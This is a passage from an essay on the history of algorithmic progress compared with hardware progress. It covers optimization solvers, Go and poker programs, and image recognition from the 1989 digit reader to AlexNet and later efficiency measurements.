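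More computing power would have done little for the old solvers. Giving them a day instead of two hours let them solve only 14 more problems. On the Pentium III, at a twentieth of the speed, the new solvers' 104 seconds would become about 35 minutes, or at worst about five hours if they also lost the benefit of the modern machine's eight cores. If the problems fit in memory, software was the limiting factor for most of those 149 in 2001.

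Some of the measured software gain came from hardware, though, because the new solvers could use all eight cores and the old ones mostly used one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on the same public problems.

Robert Bixby, who created CPLEX and later co-founded its rival Gurobi, gives a more dramatic example in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), a linear production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On the same 2 GHz Pentium 4, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a 43,500-fold speed-up over 1988. The method was still the simplex algorithm that George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain came from better ways of carrying it out.

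That model is far from typical. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that software improvements between 1988 and 2004 made solving linear problems 3,300 times faster on average, compared with a 1,600-fold speedup from better machines.

The mixed-integer figures are much less certain. Bixby compared each version of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 with the next and multiplied the gains, for a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last versions, which found a 68-fold speedup. The direct figure is probably too low, because the 1991 version solved 15% of the problems before time ran out. But each step in the multiplied figure averages over a different group of problems, so the total need not match the speedup on any fixed group.

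Bixby's best-known claim is that 2015 software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times as fast as 1991 software on a 2015 machine. The claim seems to rest on the multiplied figure of 29,000. With 68 instead, the two combinations would be about equally fast.

### Methods that could have arrived earlier

The best evidence of a lag comes from cutting planes. Ralph Gomory invented a general-purpose version in 1958 and extended it to mixed-integer problems in 1960. *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) recounts that researchers and textbook writers dismissed the cuts as impractical for three decades, although hardly anyone had tested them. In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to test them. Branch and bound alone solved 55% of a standard set of problems, and adding Gomory's cuts raised that to 86%. When they submitted the paper, one referee said it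 contained nothing new, and another doubted the results and asked for the code.

Cornuéjols gives three reasons why the cuts worked this time. The team added many cuts at once instead of one, combined them with branch and bound, and had more stable software for solving the underlying linear problems. None of the three is a faster computer. But because the cuts needed stable linear solvers, their lag was shorter than the 33 years between invention and test.

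Other cutting planes had already worked on the computers of the 1980s. By Bixby's account, two research groups modified commercial solvers in 1983 and 1987 and solved real problems that had looked intractable. Yet commercial solvers kept essentially the methods of the 1970s until 1998, when the CPLEX team set out to add some thirty years of theory. The resulting version was more than ten times as fast as its predecessor. Cutting planes as a group seem to have lagged the hardware by about 15 years, counting from the 1983 demonstration to their inclusion in a solver that ordinary customers could buy. In tests of a 2002 version of CPLEX, the cuts together made it 54 times as fast. Hardware would have taken about seven years to provide the same gain at the 1990s rate of price decline.

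Hardware had limited earlier solvers. Gomory's first computer had about 100 characters of memory and could handle problems with four or five variables. In the 1960s a leading solver stored its data on tape, which forced it to follow each branch of the search tree to the bottom before trying another. The next generation of IBM machines removed that restriction, and better search strategies followed in the early 1970s.

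Memory remained the limit much longer for the largest linear problems. Bixby's factor of 1,600 for machine speed implies that the 2003 version of CPLEX would have needed only about a day to solve the planning model on a 1988 computer, but that computer could not have held the model in memory. Even in 1999, a PC with 512 MB of memory could handle linear models only moderately larger than this one. Koch and colleagues also describe a model with 29 million variables, published in 2008, that needed at least 256 GB. The first person to solve it, in 2009, did not have enough memory, and the run took 139 days.

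It is harder to say when hardware could first have run clause learning. Fichte and colleagues could not test machines from much before 1999, because modern operating systems and solvers need about 1 GB of memory. But a formula with 50,000 short clauses, plus 10,000 learned clauses of 100 terms each, takes only about 5 MB, which a good workstation of the late 1980s could have held. Speed would have been a bigger problem. At the 1 MIPS that Moravec considered typical for AI programs before 1990, a 15-minute run on the Pentium III would have taken more than ten days. Clause learning could have run ten years before Grasp, but probably only on much smaller problems, where its advantage would have been harder to notice.

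Researchers also needed problems to test their methods on. A common file format for SAT solvers appeared in 1993, and large formulas from hardware checking followed later in the decade. Ceria tested Gomory's cuts on a public collection that had appeared only in 1992. Bixby spent almost twenty years gathering models from companies and universities. Running 1,892 of them on twelve versions of CPLEX, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per run, could have taken up to 21 years of machine time, so Bixby used a bank of identical computers. Few developers in the 1980s could have run tests on that scale.

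### Solvers and graphics processors

Newcomers have recently caught up with the established companies. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, report that three solvers from Chinese companies, all released since 2019, held the top three places on the main mixed-integer benchmark. They warn that benchmark rankings can mislead, because developers raised even an old version of CPLEX to top performance just by tuning its settings to the test problems.

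Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most recent AI, have so far helped only some kinds of solver. A GPU is fast when it applies the same instruction to many pieces of data, but each branch of a mixed-integer search may need a different calculation. For linear problems, researchers have turned to methods built from simpler, repetitive steps. These methods beat traditional solvers on some extremely large problems, although their answers are usually less precise. A GPU solves one related class of problems in 10 to 60 seconds, while earlier solvers on ordinary processors took dozens of hours.

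Huang and colleagues found no comparable success for mixed-integer problems, and most established commercial solvers did not yet use GPUs. SAT solvers have not gained much from massive parallelism either, according to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*. Today's GPUs may already be powerful enough to solve problems that no current solver can, but nobody can measure that lag until someone finds a method for solving them on GPUs.

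## Go and poker: when new methods arrived and what hardware they used

The search methods that beat Kasparov made little progress in Go, a game where two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround the most territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives the number of legal moves per turn as about 250 in Go and 35 in chess. Looking four turns ahead, two by each player, therefore means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go.

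Faster computers could have made up for some of that, but programmers also had no good way to score a Go position, and searching deeper does little good if the program misjudges the positions it reaches. A chess program can get a rough score just by counting pieces. In Go all stones are worth the same, and the score depends on which groups will survive and how much territory they will control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the failure of hand-written evaluation functions to the way these judgements depend on the whole board.

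### Random games in place of an evaluation function

Amateur Go players hold kyu grades, which count down to 1 as they improve, and then dan grades, which count up. One grade is worth about one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year over three decades.

Computer Go progressed slowly and unevenly in the 1990s. In the Ing challenges, which ran until 2000, the year's best program played strong teenagers with a large handicap in its favour. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but once stayed the same for three years. Overall, it fell by slightly less than a stone a year.

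Grace had no data on the computers these programs used, so the effect of hardware before 2006 is unknown. But compute per dollar took four years to grow tenfold, and programs gained less than four stones in that time. A tenfold increase in hardware therefore added less than four stones, and probably much less, since the programs were improving too.

In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which does not need a hand-written evaluation function. To score a position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends and the winner is easy to determine. A single playout gives almost no information about the position, so the program runs thousands and uses the share of wins as the score.

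Random playouts alone had given only weak amateur play in 2003. Coulom's method also builds a search tree and chooses which moves to test with more playouts. Suppose after 100 playouts each, move A has won 60 times, B 45 times and C 30 times. The program then runs most of its playouts on A and the replies to it, with an occasional one on B or C in case the early results were misleading. For each playout, it picks the move with the highest sum of win rate and a bonus that shrinks each time it tries that move.

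In a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, GnuGo, which used the best methods from before 2006, had an Elo rating of 431, while Crazy Stone, which used Monte Carlo tree search, had 1929. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one. Grace cites measurements on three programs of the newer type, in which each doubling of compute added around 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. At that rate, the extra hardware explains only about 500 points of the roughly 1,500-point gap.

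Software also mattered among the newer programs. MoGo, one of the best in 2008, played about as well with 64 playouts a move as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024. The program Zen was gaining nearly one dan a year on the KGS server, where one dan corresponds to about 230 Elo points. If Zen's compute grew as fast as compute per dollar did in the 1990s, hardware accounted for about a third of that gain. Grace estimates about half, which could be right if the programmers were also moving to larger machines.

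On a rough estimate, hardware fast enough for Monte Carlo tree search existed at least seven years before the method did. Fuego, another program of this type, was 717 points above GnuGo with 100,000 playouts a move. If each halving of the playouts took away 100 points, Fuego would have matched GnuGo at about 800 playouts, or perhaps a few thousand, because each halving loses more points when there are fewer playouts. AlphaGo ran about 1,000 playouts a second on each processor thread. Judging by the chess benchmarks, a 1999 PC was roughly a tenth as fast, so it would have needed between 8 and 40 seconds a move to match GnuGo.

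### AlphaGo

By 2015 the best Go programs had reached 6 dan on the KGS server, a strong amateur level, and many experts thought beating a professional was at least a decade away. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network suggests promising moves, which reduces the number of moves to search. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as playouts by AlphaGo's strongest policy network and used 15,000 times less computation.

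DeepMind trained the first policy network on about 30 million positions from human games, using 50 GPUs for three weeks. It then improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself for a day, and trained the value network on 50 GPUs for a week. Judging by the size of the networks and the number of training steps, the total was roughly 10^20 FLOP.

Without its networks, AlphaGo had a rating of 1457 on a machine with 48 processors. The networks, running on eight GPUs, raised that to 2890. If each doubling of computing power added 100 points, AlphaGo would have needed about 20,000 times as much to make the same gain from ordinary playouts alone, and diminishing returns would raise that figure.

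More hardware helped much less. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, along with 40 times as many ordinary processors, added only 278 points.

### How much the first success wasted

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and no playouts. A single network played against itself, using a tree search to improve each move, and then learned to predict the search's chosen moves and the winner. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger.

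AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It played those games on 4 TPUs, Google's custom AI chips, while its opponent used 48. The table gives ratings at five seconds a move, including for a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind trained for 40 days.

| Program | Hardware while playing | Elo |
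|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 processor | 431 |
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 32 processors | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version, 2015 | 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | One evaluation per move | 3055 |

The last row best shows how much computation was wasted. The network evaluated each position once, played the move it rated highest, and came within 90 points of a program that had used 176 GPUs for five seconds. Better chips account for some of the savings between versions. DeepMind (2017) attributes the savings first to hardware and, more recently, to algorithms.

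Training took more computation, however. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 network evaluations for each move. If the games averaged 200 moves, this took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 300 times as much as the first AlphaGo. The earlier system had needed much less computation because it learned from human games.

KataGo removed most of that extra computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play on about 27 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of DeepMind's method, which had taken 74 GPU-years, about fifty times as much.

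Wu measured the contribution of each technique by leaving it out of a two-day run. The most valuable one trained the network to predict who would end up owning each point on the board, as well as who would win. If the network misjudged one corner and lost, the training data then showed which corner it had misjudged. Without these extra predictions, training to the same strength took 1.65 times as long. Another technique used quick searches for three-quarters of the moves, which produced more finished games to learn from. Without it, training took 1.37 times as long.

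The six factors Wu measured multiply to only about 9, well short of 50. Wu thinks 9 understates the true gain, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and suspects that engineering differences explain some of the remaining gap. The factor of 50 is also rough, because Wu had to estimate ELF's computation from its published games.

### When a top Go program became affordable

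Assuming a V100 cost $2 an hour to rent in 2019, KataGo's main run cost about $25,000. According to AI Impacts' price trends, the price of computation fell tenfold every four years before 2011 and every 10 to 16 years after that. At those rates, the same run would have cost $100,000 sometime between 2010 and 2013, and $1 million in about 2007. These dates are probably a few years too early, because the V100 has special circuits for neural networks that older GPUs lacked. A well-funded laboratory could therefore have paid for the run by about 2010, six years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, with a plausible range of three to eight years.

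The hardware to play at this level existed much earlier. One evaluation of AlphaGo Zero's large network takes about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors could have done that in about 10 seconds in 1997, assuming they ran at 30% of their peak speed. With a trained network, Deep Blue could have played Go at a rating above Fan Hui's 2908, even without its chess chips. But training KataGo took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which would have taken the same processors almost 4,000 years.

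Early experiments also suggest that hardware held back training. Researchers had been training neural networks to play Go through self-play since 1994, but the networks had reached only a weak amateur level. The researchers had part of the right idea but far too little compute to make it work.

By about 2010, what Go programs lacked was software. Monte Carlo tree search was available, but the networks behind AlphaGo Zero borrowed heavily from later work on image recognition. DeepMind found that one borrowed design, the residual network, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

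A laboratory in 2010 would also have needed compute for experiments. Wu's ten comparison runs of two days each took about as much computation as the main run, and Wu could build on several larger projects that had already shown the method worked. People have since used far more computation to make KataGo stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at over 15,000 V100 GPU-days, about 30 times the original run.

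### Exchanging training compute for playing compute

A program with a weaker network can compensate by searching more when it plays. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra search is needed to do this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so Jones could train about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

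On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute let Jones cut playing compute by a factor of about 15 without losing strength. This works until the search has shrunk to a single position. Where more compute still helped, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

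If Go followed the same rule, a laboratory that used 176 GPUs for playing instead of one could have managed with about 80 times less training compute. A top program would then have been feasible several years earlier. But AlphaGo's results suggest that playing compute replaces less training compute in Go. At the Hex rate, going from 8 GPUs to 280 should have added about 650 points, more than twice what AlphaGo gained. The link between training compute and strength seems to be more general. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar link in Connect Four and Pentago.

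### Poker

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so a predictable player loses. If someone bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold. A good strategy therefore assigns a probability to each action. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player always has a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call a pair of such strategies a Nash equilibrium.

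Counterfactual regret minimization, which dates from 2007, finds these strategies through self-play:

1. The program starts by acting at random and plays a hand against itself.
2. At each decision by one player, it works out how much better or worse every other action would have done.
3. It adds the differences to a running total for each action, called the regret.
4. In later hands it chooses actions with higher regret more often, and then repeats the process.

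In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chose rock and lost to paper would have scored one point more with paper, which draws, and two points more with scissors, which wins. Under the simplest version of the method, the player would next choose paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time. This mix keeps shifting, but its average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time.

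Pluribus used a version of this method for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. The mathematical guarantee doesn't hold with six players, but *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reported that Pluribus beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands. The chance of doing that well by luck alone was about 1 in 36.

To keep the game manageable, Pluribus treats similar hands as identical while it computes its basic strategy, and considers at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Computing that strategy took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and cost about $144 at the cheapest cloud rates. Pluribus then played on two processors. The forum post *Let's Read* prices those at $500 each, plus $750 for the memory.

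At the same price trends as for Go, Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost $10,000 to compute in about 2006 and $100,000 in about 2002. These dates assume the cheap cloud rates charged for spare capacity, and at full price each would be perhaps two years later. Memory is a bigger problem, because the computation needed up to 512 GB. The history of optimization solvers suggests that this was still too much for most researchers in 2009. A coarser strategy would have needed less memory but played worse. Given these price and memory limits, a research group could probably first have bought the computation between 2006 and 2010, roughly a decade before Pluribus.

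Most of the ideas date from that decade. A faster form of regret minimization, which samples only some of the possible actions, appeared in 2009. Pluribus also needed a way to look a few moves ahead, which Brown and Sandholm published only in 2018. Chess-style search fails in poker because a position has no fixed value. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program assumes that its opponent will choose at random, every move looks equally good. The program may then play rock every time, and a real opponent would switch to paper. Pluribus avoids this by letting each player in its search choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand, which penalizes predictable play. A further improvement, from 2019, more quickly reduces the influence of the program's poor early play.

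Brown and Sandholm's earlier program, Libratus, is the best evidence that software rather than hardware held back six-player poker. Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player game in 2017. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it used about 15 million core-hours to develop its strategies and 1,400 cores to play. Brown and Sandholm therefore already had about 1,200 times as much computing time as Pluribus would need.

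## Image recognition: from handwritten digits to AlexNet

AlphaGo's neural networks used a design from image recognition research. Image recognition programs learn from labelled pictures, so a shortage of data, as well as of hardware or ideas, could have held them back. Researchers can also use image recognition to test directly what modern methods could have achieved with a 1980s computer.

### Convolution and backpropagation

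A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In a plain network, every unit in the first layer is connected to every pixel. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and calculates the weighted sum at each position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges can detect them anywhere. This takes far fewer weights. Connecting 64 units to every pixel of a 16 × 16 image takes 16,384 weights, but a 5 × 5 filter applied at 64 positions has only 25. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, which lets the network detect edges first, then loops and whole digits.

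Backpropagation is the method for adjusting the weights. The program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the correct label, and works backwards to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Suppose a network with two weights multiplies an input of 1 by 2 and then by 3. The output is 6, but the right answer is 5. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, because the second weight triples the change. Raising the second weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02. The program lowers both weights slightly, the first by one and a half times as much as the second, and moves on to the next image.

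### The 1989 digit reader, rebuilt in 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images, or about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, and lasted three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast.

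The copy is approximate. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from MNIST, a later collection. He also had to guess some of the wiring. The copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in 1989. Karpathy then added modern methods one at a time, keeping each change, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Version | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
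| 1989 methods | 23 | 4.09% |
| + an error measure designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW, a modern rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 3.59% |
| + shifting training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with seven times the images | 100 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with seven times the images | – | 1.25% |

After the first change, the network got every training image right, but its test error rose slightly because it had memorized those images, a problem called overfitting. Shifting the images and using dropout both make memorizing harder. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. ReLU, a simpler function for the units, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Karpathy found that neither ReLU nor extra passes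 helped much on their own.

With all the modern methods, the network made about 60% fewer errors. The 80 passes would have taken the Sun workstation almost 12 days instead of three, which was still practical in 1989. Training on the extra images would have taken about three months, because a hundred passes through 50,000 images is 30 times as much training as the original run.

After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. The next step would have been a bigger network, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks. Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer design, and it did worse than the convolutional network of the same size. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, take this as a sign that some newer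 designs are partly adaptations to bigger computers, as Christiano had suggested for chess programs.

### Digits and traffic signs on graphics processors

MNIST has had the same 60,000 training images since 1998, so more data cannot explain later records, apart from distorted copies that researchers made of those images. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used an old method, ordinary backpropagation, to train a plain network with 12 million weights and no convolution. It misread only 0.35% of the test digits, a new record.

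Training took 115 hours on a GPU, which ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. An ordinary processor alone would have taken about six months. When MNIST was new, processors were at least 20 times slower, and the same training would have taken ten years. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

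An earlier result weakens that conclusion. In 2003, a convolutional network trained without a GPU reached an error rate of 0.40%. Both that network and the 2010 one were trained on copies of the digits with the same kind of distortion. A better design had therefore achieved almost as much as a faster chip did seven years later.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, then trained convolutional networks on GPUs, which cut the training time for large networks from months to days. This made deeper networks practical, and going from two layers to seven reduced the error on MNIST from 1.02% to 0.35%. Later that year their method won a traffic sign recognition contest. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives the winning entry's error rate as 0.56%, half that of the human test subjects. The entry averaged the answers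 of several networks, an approach that Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) applied to other tasks in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*.

### AlexNet and when its training became affordable

Recognizing ordinary photographs is much harder, because the same object can appear at any angle and against any background. ImageNet, a collection first published in 2009, had enough examples for researchers to attempt it, and grew to more than 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 categories, for training. The usual score is the top-5 error, the percentage of test images for which the right label isn't among the program's five best guesses.

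*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet. Their entry won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2%.

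AlexNet can be compared with the 1989 digit reader and with LeNet-5, the version LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. The compute figure for LeNet-5 is a rough estimate based on its size and about 20 training passes through MNIST.

| | Digit reader, 1989 | LeNet-5, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
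| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^12 | 4.7 × 10^17 |

Between 1998 and 2012, the number of training images rose 20-fold and the compute about 160,000-fold. The basic method stayed the same, but several details changed. In a small test, a network with ReLU learned six times as fast as one with the older type of unit. Dropout reduced overfitting, and so did training on random crops and mirror images of the photographs.

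AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost about $500 each when they came out. Cireşan's group was using these cards by January 2011, so anyone with $1,000 could have bought the same pair at least a year and a half before the 2012 contest. If prices fell tenfold every four years, which is AI Impacts' rate for that period, equivalent hardware would have cost $10,000 in about 2006 and $100,000 in about 2002. These prices are for buying the hardware, so the owner could also use it for experiments, at about 60 runs a year.

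The earlier dates are doubtful, because GPUs sped up neural networks suddenly and were hard to program before Nvidia released its CUDA language in 2007. Without GPUs, a laboratory would have needed many ordinary computers. Judging by Cireşan and colleagues' measurements, one GTX 580 was as fast as roughly 100 desktop processors from 2008. A hundred such PCs, costing perhaps $100,000 in total, could have trained AlexNet in 11 days, plus the time needed to pass data between them. Better use of each processor might have reduced the number of PCs several-fold.

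On these figures, a well-funded laboratory could probably have paid for AlexNet's training by around 2006, six years before the network appeared, though the gap could plausibly be anywhere from four to ten years. A group with only a few thousand dollars could not have done so until about 2008. Graphics cards that year had roughly a third of the memory and speed of those used for AlexNet, so the group would have needed about six cards instead of two.

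### Whether data was the missing input

The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* calls ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue, but its new prologue explains that deep networks had needed far more computation as well as far more labelled data.

The contest results show that data alone was not enough. The best entry in the 2010 contest had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the best result published on the same test before AlexNet was 25.7%. Both methods relied on hand-designed features. AlexNet learned from the same 1.2 million images and had an error of 17.0%.

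But AlexNet could hardly have succeeded with much less data. Most earlier collections had only tens of thousands of labelled images. Even with 1.2 million images, the network overfitted badly unless Krizhevsky and colleagues used both random crops and dropout. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so the training set supplied about 12 million bits to set the network's 60 million parameters. With a twentieth of the images, Krizhevsky's team would have needed a much smaller network.

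Adding images beyond the contest set lowered error no more than adding compute did. One network's error fell from 18.2% to 16.6% when it was given an extra layer and first trained on all 15 million photographs. Averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest images gave an error of 16.4%.

If the affordability estimate is right, data was the limiting factor from about 2006 until ImageNet appeared in 2009. Someone might have built a similar dataset sooner, but probably not much sooner, because ImageNet's creators gathered pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, also credit researchers' decision to concentrate on the right problem, which more hardware would not have provided.

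Software and researchers' beliefs caused most of the remaining delay of about three years. ReLU was only two years old in 2012 and dropout was new, but lacking them might have slowed an earlier attempt without preventing it. AlexNet's smaller refinements to its layers and its use of two cards to train a larger network together reduced the top-5 error by less than 3 points, compared with its lead of almost 9 points over older methods. But few people were trying to train such networks. By the account in the prologue, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

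### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives another reason for the long wait. Hooker says that a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, even though researchers had most of the components by 1989. Training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is much faster on a chip that works on many entries at once. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time fetching data from memory.

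Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people bought them to pay for new generations. Video games eventually created a mass market for GPUs, which happened to be good at the arithmetic neural networks use. According to Hooker, a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats, and a year later another project did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

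Software also put neural networks at a disadvantage. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers' favourite programming languages were Lisp and Prolog, which suited rules and logic but were awkward for writing neural networks.

This complicates any measure of software lag that treats hardware as a single quantity. A laboratory in 2002 might have had enough total FLOP/s for AlexNet, but spread over hundreds of machines that exchanged data slowly. As Hooker acknowledges, the idea is hard to test because nobody can rerun the 1990s with different chips. Chips were also not the only problem, since better methods would have removed more than half of the 1989 digit reader's errors on the same workstation.

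Designs that are at a disadvantage today provide better evidence. Capsule networks, a 2017 attempt to make image recognition less sensitive to the angle of view, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips designed around transformers could discourage work on text diffusion, an alternative type of language model that refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word.

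### Progress after AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations this took. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, partly because newer networks needed fewer passes through the images and partly because each pass took less compute. Ajeya Cotra later used this result in a forecast of when AI might transform the economy.

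| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute as AlexNet per pass through the training data, but it matched AlexNet's accuracy in 8 passes instead of 90. Some newer networks, such as VGG-11, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, although VGG-11 later reached a higher one.

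The factor of 44 depends on choices that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Shrinking the weight adjustments gradually instead of in steps often made a newer network look two to four times as efficient. The factor also leaves out the computation used in the automated search that helped design EfficientNet.

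Hernandez and Brown think the figure probably underestimates total algorithmic progress, because it starts from AlexNet and so leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods. They also estimated the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They multiplied the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. This estimate assumes that a saving measured on a small task also applies to much larger runs.

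Erdil and Besiroglu analysed the published results of 124 image models. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year, using the year as a proxy for better algorithms. They estimated that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had found.

The halving time is very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a halving time of nine months gives a gain of about 650-fold, while 25 months gives only about 10-fold and 4 months gives about 2 million-fold.

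The rate also depends on the accuracy chosen. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is about eight months for a network that gets 60% of images right on its first guess, and less than one month at 88%. An old design might never reach 88%, however much compute it had, just as Rebel could not reach the level of modern chess programs. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage in language models grew with compute, which is another reason to doubt that a single rate applies at every scale.

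Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit among compute, data and algorithms by changing these inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the results.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet (2012) to ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) to ViT-e (2022) | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed more in the first few years, and compute and data contributed more later. Averaging over every order in which the improvements could be counted avoids choosing one order arbitrarily, but it doesn't identify which factor was limiting progress. The percentages also can't show whether data held the field back before 2012, because every comparison starts with a network that already had ImageNet. AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same images, so none of the improvement between them could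 be attributed to data.

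## Language models: how much of the gain came from better algorithms

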